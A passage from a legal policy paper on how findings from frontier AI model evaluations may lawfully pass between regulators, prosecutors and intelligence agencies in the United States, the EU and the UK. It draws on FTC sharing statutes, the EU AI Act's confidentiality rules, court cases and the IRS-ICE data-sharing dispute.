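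The remedy was money, so the developer might not be able to stop the transfer. But Congress should be careful about promising developers secrecy and later opening their files to every department. Listing the permitted recipients and uses from the start would be cheaper.

A developer could argue that its situation differs from that of the data submitted after 1978 in *Monsanto*, because the developer gets no registration or other benefit in return for a compulsory test. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that permission to sell raisins wasn't a special benefit that could justify taking part of a grower's crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* because that case involved hazardous substances, and a regulator would argue that a frontier model is hazardous too.

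The government also has a good argument about harm, because a secret training method loses much of its value when a competitor obtains it, but usually not when a prosecutor reads about it in a confidential file. A claim based only on sharing between agencies would therefore be weaker than Monsanto's, even if the government had promised by statute not to share.

### Two working models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares evidence with agencies that promise in writing to keep it confidential. In *Interco v. FTC* (1979), a federal court allowed the FTC to give companies' documents, including trade secrets, to state attorneys general who promised confidentiality. Congress wrote a similar procedure into law the following year.

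Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b–2, the FTC appoints a custodian for documents and testimony it compels in an investigation. A federal law enforcement agency that wants copies must ask in writing, and one of its officers must certify that the agency will keep the material confidential and use it only for "official law enforcement purposes". The agency must also follow the FTC's own conditions. State law enforcement agencies must give the same certificate. Foreign law enforcement agencies must meet further conditions, including having a legal basis for keeping the material secret and, for criminal cases, getting the U.S. Attorney General's approval.

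The procedure creates a record of who received what, which helps in a later dispute. But it only weakly limits the purposes for which the material can be used. A prosecutor investigating securities fraud can sign the certificate as easily as one investigating deceptive advertising, because both enforce the law. The statute requires the FTC to notify a company when Congress asks for material the company has marked confidential, but not when another agency does. The statute also doesn't mention conclusions that FTC staff draw from the material, so the certificate should cover those too.

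Federal banking law limits the loss of legal privilege when banks share documents with their supervisors. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company gives up its privilege against everyone if it voluntarily shows such a document to the government. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives a document to a supervisor in the course of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone except that supervisor. 12 U.S.C. 1821(t) preserves the privilege when a supervisor passes the document to another federal agency.

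An AI regulator could use such a rule after an incident. The best account of what went wrong may be a frank report by the developer's lawyers, but the developer will hesitate to volunteer it if opponents in other lawsuits could then demand it. This concern already applies to OpenAI, which eight state attorneys general sued in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

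| | FTC | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule protects | Documents and testimony that the FTC has compelled | Privileged material that a bank gives its supervisor |
| What a recipient must do | Certify confidentiality and law enforcement use | Nothing under the privilege provisions, though supervisors have separate confidentiality rules |
| What the recipient may do with the facts | Use them for any official law enforcement purpose | The privilege provisions set no limit |
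| What the company gains | A record of transfers and an exemption from FOIA | The right to keep claiming privilege against others |

An AI statute could combine the certificate with the privilege rule. It would also need the list of permitted uses that both models lack.

### Referral for prosecution

A civil regulator may usually pass evidence to prosecutors while its own case continues, unless there is a limit on how the evidence can be used. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the government sent written questions to a health-food company in a civil case while the Food and Drug Administration was considering a prosecution. A vice-president answered them, and a court later convicted him, the company's president and the company of offences involving misbranded drugs. The two men complained that the civil case had helped the prosecutors.

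The Supreme Court rejected the complaint. A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, and the vice-president could have claimed his own but chose to answer. The Court suggested that the result might have been different if the government had brought the civil case solely to get evidence for a prosecution, or had not told the defendant that it was considering prosecution.

In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated executives of FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal-imaging equipment, while working quietly with federal prosecutors. The trial judge thought the SEC had deceived the executives and dismissed the charges. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, reversed the dismissal. A standard SEC form had warned the executives that prosecutors might use their evidence, and when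 a defence lawyer asked about a criminal inquiry, SEC staff declined to answer and referred him to the prosecutors.

Officials who have given fair warning may keep quiet about a criminal inquiry, but they may not lie about it. Even a literally true answer can be deceitful. In *United States v. Tweel* (1977), a tax agent told a taxpayer's accountant that no "special agent", meaning a criminal investigator, was involved in an audit, but did not mention that the Justice Department's organised crime section had requested the audit. A federal appeals court held that the government could not use the records it had obtained this way.

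An AI agency that can refer cases to prosecutors should therefore put a warning in every access order and give it to each engineer before an interview. Engineers need the warning more than the company does because, unlike the company, they can refuse to incriminate themselves. Even with a warning, a test programme that exists mainly to gather criminal evidence would fail under *Ferguson*, the hospital drug-testing case.

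### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

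On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported both steps and noted in early November that the FTC had not announced formal action against either company.

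Other federal bodies may hold findings that would help the FTC. The table gives the likely position without the developer's separate consent.

| Holder | Finding | Could the FTC receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Results of voluntary tests | Probably, if the testing agreement allows it and Commerce has general authority to share |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified benchmark results | Cleared staff could read them if the rules on early access allow it, but using them in open court would be difficult |
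| White House task force | Incident reports from developers | Probably, unless the terms on which it collects them forbid it |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Threat data that companies shared under the 2015 cyber statute | Not for an ordinary consumer protection case, which isn't among the permitted purposes |
| Justice Department | Evidence before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges | Normally only with a court order |

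The last row shows that information passes more easily from civil regulators to prosecutors than in the other direction. Civil regulators usually need only the kind of authority or certificate described above, while grand jury secrecy restricts what prosecutors may share with regulators.

Even where CAISI may lawfully share test results with the FTC, it has good reason to be reluctant. Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing, and they probably would if their results became evidence in an FTC case. The Commerce Department's lawyer would also have to explain how helping the FTC serves CAISI's own purpose. A referral is easier to defend if the tests contradict a safety claim the company makes to customers, because the finding then bears directly on whether the company deceived them.

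Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has told developers to report incidents promptly, and defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build the reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice-chair of the task force. A developer that reports a breach to the task force may therefore be telling the head of an agency that is already investigating it.

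Nobody has identified a statute that limits the use of these reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter includes the question of whether reporting should become a legal duty. The task force's 120-day term began on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so its advice is due in mid-February 2027. If Congress then creates the duty, it should decide at the same time whether the FTC may use the reports.

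A statute that restricts transfers between agencies also has to address demands for the developer's copy, because the FTC could still ask developers for the same material. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information on their AI partnerships, including what they had given any other government body in related inquiries. It could similarly demand reports that developers had sent to the task force or to CAISI.

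The FTC can also demand private evaluators' files. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, which led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not normally block a lawful FTC demand for the private version of its report. The same applies to the external auditors who, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), will monitor model safety under the White House accord. Developers and auditors should therefore assume that the FTC may read their records.

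### State attorneys general

State attorneys general are natural recipients of the FTC's evidence because they enforce similar consumer protection laws. The eight suing OpenAI could ask the FTC for documents it has compelled the company to produce, and their lawsuit would count as a law enforcement purpose. The FTC may refuse, since the statute permits sharing with states but doesn't require it.

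The main risk is that a state will have to release the FTC's material under its own public records law. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal officials, not state ones, and FOIA's exemptions don't apply to state agencies. Congress required foreign agencies to show that they have a legal basis for keeping the material secret, but it did not expressly require the same of states. The FTC's lawyer should ask each attorney general which exemption in the state's public records law would cover the documents. If there isn't one, the state may have to give them to a newspaper that requests them, even if the attorney general promised in good faith to keep them confidential.

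To share findings with states, federal agencies other than the FTC would each need authority in their own statutes, because the FTC's statute doesn't cover them and the Paperwork Reduction Act covers only exchanges between federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act's transmission clauses would provide such authority. California's SB 53 already lets state officials send developers' incident reports to the federal government.

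### Intelligence agencies

In a 1981 opinion, *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the Commerce Department could give confidential information from exporters to intelligence and law enforcement agencies if the Secretary of Commerce determined that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. They added that the President could direct the Secretary to make that determination.

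That power came from the export statute, so CAISI can't use it for AI test results. But the example shows that a national-interest exception would give a developer little protection, because the administration that wants the information also decides whether the exception applies.

Intelligence agencies may receive some findings without another agency passing them on, because the NSA administers the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, as SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* reports. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies keep and pass on information about American companies only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. A President can change either order without Congress.

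The FTC's statute is stricter. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are not ordinary law enforcement agencies, so they could not easily obtain compelled documents on a law enforcement certificate. The FBI could, because it does both law enforcement and intelligence work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force on which Ferguson sits, but that gives him no right to read the FTC's files. Ferguson's staff should keep those files out of the task force's meetings unless the company consents or a recipient qualifies under the statute.

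## Passing findings between authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep a developer's secrets, but it doesn't limit the purposes for which the Commission may use information about a frontier model. The Court of Justice has set such limits in competition cases and could do so again. In the United Kingdom, two statutes forbid officials to pass on what they learn about a company unless a listed exception applies. Neither statute covers what developers voluntarily give the AI Security Institute.

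### What Article 78 restricts

Article 78, the AI Act's general confidentiality clause, binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the Act for AI systems), the bodies that certify products, and everyone else involved in applying the Act. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, the clause covers information "obtained in carrying out their tasks". That probably includes test scores that officials calculated themselves, although American freedom-of-information law may not protect such scores.

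Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security and legal proceedings. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

Article 78 of the Act limits authorities to requesting what is "strictly necessary", but it doesn't apply that test to what they pass on. An official who lawfully holds a test log therefore needn't meet the test again before sending the log to another authority, and a provider that wants to rely on strict necessity should object when the request arrives. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reads the test as a limit on disclosure and argues that it sets too high a bar for regulators. It also objects, correctly, that the Act doesn't define the term.

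Article 78 also preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. This doesn't create a new legal gateway (a provision that permits a particular disclosure). To send a developer's messages to a tax authority, for example, the AI Office would have to find a gateway elsewhere.

Before disclosing certain sensitive information exchanged in confidence, authorities must consult the national authority that supplied it and the police force or border agency that uses the AI system. Article 78 does not give developers a right to be consulted.

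Duties to provide information under national criminal law also remain in force. EU law makes the Commission's archives inviolable, so a prosecutor can't simply search its offices, but the Commission must sometimes help. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fishing quota fraud asked for reports by Commission inspectors. The Court of Justice ordered the Commission to hand them over unless it could show that disclosure would interfere with the Community's functioning or independence. A judge investigating the theft of model weights could make a similar request.

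The Commission and member states may also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the regulator that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must be necessary and comply with any relevant international agreements. The US Federal Trade Commission could qualify, but Britain's AI Security Institute might not, since it doesn't regulate anyone. Article 78 doesn't require the foreign regulator to limit how it uses the information, so the Commission should negotiate a limit in the arrangement.

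Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies and their business relations, even after they leave their jobs. Like Article 78, it mentions only disclosure, not use.

### The missing use limit

In EU competition law, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to use information from its requests, interviews and inspections "only for the purpose for which it was acquired". The Commission may share the information with national competition authorities, but under Article 12 they may use it as evidence only in competition cases on the same subject.

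The AI Act has such a limit only in Article 75a, which covers some AI systems but not models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added that article but did not change Article 78 or the articles on supervising models.

A Commission lawyer could argue that the legislators knew how to write a use limit and chose not to include one for models. A provider could answer that the Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over systems, with matching safeguards, and didn't reopen the rules on models. The provider's explanation seems more likely, but it shows only that the legislators didn't reject a limit, so a court would still have to find one in more general principles.

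The gap matters most inside the Commission, which also enforces competition law. Suppose an AI Office evaluator finds an email suggesting that two developers have agreed on prices. Article 78 would do little to stop her from sending it to the competition department, because the Commission would still hold the email and no outsider would have seen it.

The legislators did consider one such exchange. Some AI systems are part of very large online platforms, which the Commission supervises under the Digital Services Act. According to a recital in the Omnibus, information obtained under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create binding rules, and this one concerns AI systems rather than models. A model provider could still cite it as evidence that the legislators didn't want information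 to move freely between the Commission's teams.

### How the Court of Justice has filled gaps

In *Spanish Banks* (1992), Spain's competition authority had used information the Commission obtained from Spanish banks to bring its own case against them. The regulation then in force let the Commission use companies' answers only for the purpose for which it had requested them. The Court held that national authorities couldn't use the answers as evidence, either in a preliminary investigation or to justify a decision. But they didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could consider the information when deciding whether to open a case, then gather evidence under their own law.

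The regulation's written limit on use covered answers to requests and material from inspections, but not the notifications that companies filed to get their agreements approved. The Court nevertheless barred national authorities from using those notifications as evidence too. The case is therefore a useful precedent for model information, which has no written limit either.

*SEP* (1994) concerned the transfer of a company's document from the Commission to a national government. SEP, a company set up by Dutch electricity producers, had a contract to buy gas from the Norwegian company Statoil. The Commission was investigating SEP's other supplier, Gasunie, and asked to see the contract. SEP feared that the Commission would send a copy to the Dutch government, which partly owned Gasunie and could learn what Statoil, Gasunie's competitor, charged.

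The regulation required the Commission to send important documents to national authorities. The Court accepted that a ban on using the contract as evidence might not protect SEP, because officials who had read it could hardly ignore it when setting the policy of a state-owned company. If a company objects that a document contains business secrets, the Commission must therefore decide whether it does, give reasons, and let the company challenge the decision in court before sending the document. SEP still lost its appeal and had to give the contract to the Commission.

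A later case makes it harder to infer a general ban on reusing information. In *FSL* (2017), the Court allowed the Commission to prove a cartel using notes on banana prices that Italy's finance police had found during a tax investigation. The rules on exchanges between competition authorities didn't prevent the Commission from using evidence lawfully sent by another national authority, even though that authority had collected the evidence for a different purpose.

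### Whether these rules cover AI findings

*SEP* probably applies to the AI Act. In that case, the Court used a general principle protecting business secrets to qualify an express duty to send documents. The Act has a comparable duty in Article 75(3), discussed below, and nothing in its wording excludes the principle.

The European Commission's procedure for fining model providers contains similar steps. Before the Commission discloses information that a company claims is confidential, it must tell the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision and must then wait at least another week. These steps cover information obtained for formal proceedings, but the Commission can evaluate a model without opening any. A provider should therefore mark its secrets in its first reply and state that it objects to their transfer to national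 authorities, so that it can rely on *SEP* even if no proceedings begin.

It is less certain that *Spanish Banks* applies. In the provider's favour, Article 91 requires each request to state its purpose, which would be largely pointless if the Commission could then use the answer for anything. The duty to delete data also assumes that the authority obtained it for an identifiable purpose. The Court has based its limits partly on professional secrecy and the rights of the defence, which also apply outside competition law.

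However, the regulation in *Spanish Banks* had a written limit on how information could be used, which the Court could extend, while the AI Act's rules on models have no such limit. *FSL* also shows that the Court doesn't treat every change of purpose as unlawful, and some of the AI Act's gateways expressly allow information to be used under other laws.

If no gateway permits the use, a court would probably stop a national authority from using a provider's answers as evidence for an unrelated purpose, but it would probably let the authority open its own inquiry because of them. In the payroll example, the tax prosecutor could open a case because of the messages but couldn't cite them to justify his demand for the bank records. This protection is weaker than the model clause above, which puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor.

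### The AI Act's gateways

A national authority can obtain information about a model mainly through Article 75(3). Suppose the Polish market surveillance authority is investigating a recruitment tool built on another company's frontier model. It suspects the tool rejects older applicants but can't tell whether the model is the cause, and the model's provider won't answer its questions.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act* reproduces the steps. The authority must have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself and must be unable to finish its investigation without it. It then sends the AI Office a reasoned request. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool complies with the Act. The Polish officials can't demand the whole file, and they must keep what they receive confidential under Article 78.

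An AI Office official who receives such a request should tell the provider at once, because any objection based on *SEP* has to fit within the 30 days. She should also send the narrowest useful answer. In this example, a table of the model's scores by age group might be enough, without the prompts or the rest of the evaluation.

Authorities may make little use of this gateway for another year. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. National authorities can already ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if they need help with their own tasks under the Act, but the Commission doesn't have to agree.

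Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask a market surveillance authority for any documents it has created or holds under the Act, if they need them for their own work. The authority must provide access and, where necessary, get the documents from the company. The Omnibus removed wording that had limited this right to listed high-risk uses. It also lets these bodies and the authorities exchange information to enforce other EU laws, so a company can't object merely because the purpose has changed.

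Article 77 probably doesn't allow an equality body to ask the AI Office for a model evaluation, because the office acts as a market surveillance authority only for AI systems. But an equality body could ask the Polish authority for the model's scores once that authority has received them under Article 75(3), because they would then be among the documents it holds. The AI Office should take this possibility into account when it decides what to send.

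Article 77 allows exchanges of information to enforce other EU laws. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, this appears to conflict with Article 75a, which limits use of the information to the purpose of the AI Act. An equality body that receives documents through such an exchange would be safer using them to decide what to investigate, then demanding the evidence under its own powers, which the Omnibus leaves intact.

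The Act also contains several broader gateways, some of them in the European Commission's *Article 74*:

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| National competition authorities | Anything found during market surveillance that may be of interest under competition law | In an annual report |
| European Central Bank | Findings that may matter for its supervision of banks | Without delay, from national authorities that supervise banks under its system |
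| Market surveillance authority in the provider's country | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises | Promptly after the AI Office receives them |
| National authorities responsible for the AI Act | What the AI Office learns by using outside experts to monitor AI systems | As a matter of course |

The first two show how easily a gateway can undermine a purpose limit. Almost anything about a large developer might interest a competition authority, and the market surveillance authority must report it without being asked. These provisions concern AI systems and don't directly cover the Commission's model evaluations. As with Article 77, they could still be used to pass on model information that a national authority has received under Article 75(3).

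National governments also learn of a model evaluation before it starts, through the AI Board. The AI Office can and should describe the question and the proposed tests without revealing the provider's secrets.

### Data protection authorities and personal data

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned a decision by Germany's competition authority that Meta had abused its dominant position by combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites. The authority based its decision partly on a finding that Meta had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Meta objected that only data protection authorities could make that finding.

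The Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if necessary to establish an abuse. The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct, and it may not depart from any such ruling. If it is in doubt, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time, and the competition authority may go ahead if it gets no answer.

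The Court based this on the duty of sincere cooperation, which also binds EU institutions. If an evaluation showed that a model reproduced people's medical records from its training data, the AI Office would therefore have good reason to consult the responsible data protection authority before deciding whether the provider had broken the GDPR. But no provision of the Act expressly allows the Office to send that authority the evaluation file. The Court in *Meta* required authorities to cooperate but did not decide how much of a company's confidential information they may exchange.

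The AI Office could first describe the problem to the data protection authority without sending the records or the test method. The authority can then use its own GDPR powers to demand the evidence from the developer. If the authority can't understand the problem without the file, the AI Office should notify the developer, as in *SEP*, and send only the relevant part.

Data protection law also has a purpose limitation. Authorities must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR applies this rule to most national authorities, Regulation 2018/1725 applies it to the Commission, and a separate directive applies it to police and prosecutors. The AI Act leaves all three in force.

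The rule applies whenever a file contains information about identifiable people, as test logs and interview notes often do. To decide whether a new use is compatible, an authority considers how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Another law can authorise an incompatible use, but only if this is necessary and proportionate for an important public aim, such as prosecuting crime.

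For example, the AI Office might obtain logs to find out whether a model can break into computer networks. If a user had asked the model to help attack a hospital, telling the cybersecurity authorities would be closely related to the original purpose. If another user had mentioned undeclared income, passing that to a tax authority would be hard to justify without a law that allows it.

Data protection law protects the people whose data is in the file, so a developer can't use it to keep its architecture or test results secret. Removing names can help, as it does under the American Privacy Act, but replacing them with codes may not be enough if the recipient can work out who the people are. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people it describes.

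### British statutes that start with a ban

Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 protects information that public authorities, including the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), obtain under a range of competition and consumer laws. While a company exists, these authorities may not disclose information about its business unless a legal exception, called a gateway, applies. Gateways include disclosure with consent, for criminal investigations, to carry out the authority's own functions or other bodies' functions under listed statutes, and in response to some requests from overseas authorities.

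Before using a gateway, the authority must consider whether to leave out commercial information whose disclosure could significantly harm the company's legitimate interests. A body that receives information for its functions under a listed statute may use it only for those functions, and investigators who receive it for a criminal case may use it only for that case. Unlawfully disclosing or using the information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The American statute of 2002 on critical infrastructure, by contrast, punishes disclosure but not misuse.

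Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts the disclosure of information that financial regulators receive in their work, whether or not they compelled anyone to provide it. The restriction also binds anyone who obtains the information from them, directly or indirectly. If a bank tells its regulator about a fault in a frontier model it uses, the regulator needs the bank's consent to pass the information on, and the developer's consent too if the information concerns the developer. Without consent, the regulator can share it only through one of the gateways that the Treasury has set out in regulations.

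This design suits an AI regulator because an official who wants to share a finding has to identify the provision that permits it. In the United States, by contrast, federal agencies can often share unless a law clearly prevents them. But the British gateways are numerous, and a long enough list can let information travel almost as widely as it would with no ban.

A ban can also delay urgent warnings if the body that needs the information isn't on the list. Suppose the CMA, while investigating a merger, found evidence that a developer's model could help with a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute has no statutory functions, so the CMA probably couldn't use the gateway for other bodies' functions to warn it. The CMA could ask for the developer's consent, or show the institute the evidence if it needed technical help with the merger case. An AI statute should add a gateway for specific threats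 to life, whatever the recipient's legal status.

### Material given to the AI Security Institute

Neither statute covers material that a developer gives the institute for voluntary testing. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and obtains models under agreements with developers. Limits on use and disclosure depend first on those agreements. If the agreements don't settle the question, the common law of confidence applies.

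That law includes a form of purpose limitation. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), the head of tax at Britain's revenue authority had told two journalists, off the record, what he thought of a film investment company's tax schemes. The Supreme Court held this was unlawful and restated a general principle that officials who receive confidential information under a legal power, or to carry out a public duty, must not normally use it for other purposes. This principle arguably covers the institute's tests, even though developers take part voluntarily.

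The duty gives way to a strong enough public interest. In *Woolgar* (1999), police had interviewed the matron of a nursing home after a patient's death but brought no charges. The Court of Appeal allowed them to give the interview to the nursing regulator, which needed it to protect the public. The court added that the police should normally tell the person affected in time for her to go to court, much as the Commission must under *SEP*.

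The institute could rely on *Woolgar* to warn a health authority about a model that helps with a pathogen. It would have a much weaker case for sending an unrelated payroll message to the tax authorities. If the file it sends contains personal data, the institute must also comply with the UK GDPR.

A developer has less protection against disclosure to the intelligence services. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give these services information to help them carry out their functions, without breaching a duty of confidence. A service may also use information it obtained for one function to carry out another. The institute could therefore send a test log to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, without the developer's consent, though data protection law would still apply.

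If Parliament gives British officials compulsory access to frontier models, the statute could apply Part 9's disclosure ban and limits on use to the institute. It could also require notice before a transfer, except where notice would endanger someone or alert a suspect. The statute would have to specify whether section 19 still applies, because otherwise findings could go to the intelligence services even if the list of civilian recipients were strict.

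## How purpose limits hold up in practice

Purpose limits can fail because officials share information they were legally required to keep confidential, as the US tax authority did in 2025, or because they withhold information they were allowed to share, as American intelligence investigators did before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A confidential reporting scheme in aviation has largely avoided both problems for about fifty years, although the information it handles is easier to protect than a frontier developer's.

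### Tax records and immigration enforcement

After the Watergate scandal exposed how the executive branch had used tax records against its opponents, Congress rewrote the law on disclosing such records in 1976. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes tax records confidential unless the code itself authorises a disclosure. An official who wilfully breaks this rule commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

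One exception, section 6103(i)(2), lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help with crimes unrelated to tax. Few American statutes limit purpose and recipients as tightly. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the requesting agency must give the IRS the person's name and address in writing, and that only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case may receive the answer. They may use it "solely" for that case.

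The President applied the pressure through Executive Order 14243, which he signed in March 2025. The order targeted "information silos" by seeking to remove barriers to federal workers' access to government data, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS. Section 6103 still applied because an executive order can't override a statute, but an IRS official who insisted on following it was now resisting a published presidential policy.

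On 7 April the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask the IRS for the addresses of people under criminal investigation for offences such as staying in the country after a final removal order. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reported that the deal led the acting head of the IRS to resign.

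On 27 June ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS replied on 7 August with 47,289 records, covering about 46,965 individuals by TIGTA's count.

No official could have read that many requests, so the IRS automated the check. If the name and taxpayer number from ICE matched IRS records, the IRS released the address it had on file without comparing it with ICE's. The software checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which could be a ZIP code. TIGTA found that an entry recording a refusal to give an address could pass if it included a placeholder such as 99999. Thomson Reuters reported that a judge later said "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough. The IRS released 42,695 records this way, about 90% of the total released.

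When ICE had no taxpayer number, the IRS's software compared addresses so strictly that "AVENUE" didn't match "AVE". But it did almost nothing to check whether the legal condition was met.

The IRS estimates that ICE had supplied an incomplete or insufficient address for fewer than 5% of the released records. Some of the other releases may also have broken the law, because a complete address could still have been wrong, and for most records nobody checked whether it was right.

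The limit on recipients also failed. The government told a judge that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 answers. Nobody can be personally engaged in that many investigations. ICE had named the same employee as its contact on all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a press release from lawmakers who had filed a brief against the policy.

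The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled on the arrangement twice. In February 2026, in an opinion by Edwards (2026), it refused to block the agreement itself. It held that section 6103(i)(2) probably allows the IRS to disclose addresses on a valid request, even on a large scale, and that the agreement only restated existing duties. On 8 September, the court upheld an injunction against the procedure the IRS had used. That procedure ignored the statute's conditions, which the agreement had repeated. One judge, Patricia Millett, sat on both panels.

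In its September opinion, the appeals court called the procedure a "far cry" from how agencies are supposed to share data, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The court also left in place the IRS's duty to notify the trial judge, under seal if it chooses, before any further disclosure. The government complained that the injunction hampered criminal investigations. The court replied that this was "a gripe with Congress", as quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*.

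In a separate case in Massachusetts, Judge Indira Talwani barred ICE and Homeland Security from using the addresses while the lawsuit continues. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating criminal investigations from civil enforcement, according to Thomson Reuters. The government appealed. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 7 October, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

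Section 6103 held up in court, but the first injunction came 15 weeks after the IRS had sent the file to ICE. A judge can still forbid ICE to open the file, but could do little for an AI developer once a prosecutor had read its test methods. An AI agency therefore needs to check each request before sending anything.

Naming a single offence in the agreement didn't keep down the number of addresses ICE requested either, because that offence can apply to anyone who stays after a final removal order. If ICE had needed a judge's approval for each case, as the model clause above requires for prosecutions, it could not have asked for 1.28 million addresses in one letter.

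### Intelligence and criminal investigators before 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the government wiretap suspected spies and terrorists with an order from a special court. Officials must show that the target is probably an agent of a foreign power, but they don't need the evidence of a particular crime that an ordinary wiretap requires. Judges feared that prosecutors would use the Act as an easy way to collect evidence, so during the 1980s they held that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance.

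Intelligence agents could still pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors. But if prosecutors had directed the surveillance, a defendant could argue that its real purpose was criminal investigation and ask the court to exclude the evidence. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures to manage this risk. They allowed prosecutors to advise FBI intelligence agents but not direct them, and required the agents to tell prosecutors about signs of a significant federal crime.

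The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that officials almost immediately misunderstood and misapplied the procedures for sharing intelligence with prosecutors. The Justice Department office that took applications to the surveillance court became the gatekeeper for contacts with prosecutors. It had good reason to discourage these contacts, since it would have to explain any improper ones to the judges. FBI agents came to believe they couldn't share this intelligence even with criminal investigators in their own bureau, though the procedures contained no such ban.

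The surveillance court made people even more cautious about sharing information. In 2000 the Justice Department admitted errors in about 75 applications, including false statements about how well the FBI had separated its intelligence and criminal teams. The court barred one FBI agent from appearing before it again. Agents could now damage their careers by sharing too much, but faced no obvious penalty for sharing too little.

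In August 2001 an FBI analyst learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. A New York agent investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, a navy destroyer, asked to join the search. The analyst told him that he couldn't, because he was a criminal investigator. He protested by email that "someday someone will die". The FBI assigned the search to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The intelligence agent had not found al-Mihdhar by 11 September, when al-Mihdhar and four others hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon.

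The Commission concluded that the analyst had misread the rules. The agent could have searched for al-Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole investigation, and the National Security Agency had already agreed to let him see its information. He might still have failed, because he would have had less than two weeks to search. The CIA had also known for more than a year that al-Mihdhar held an American visa, so the rules on sharing were only one of several causes.

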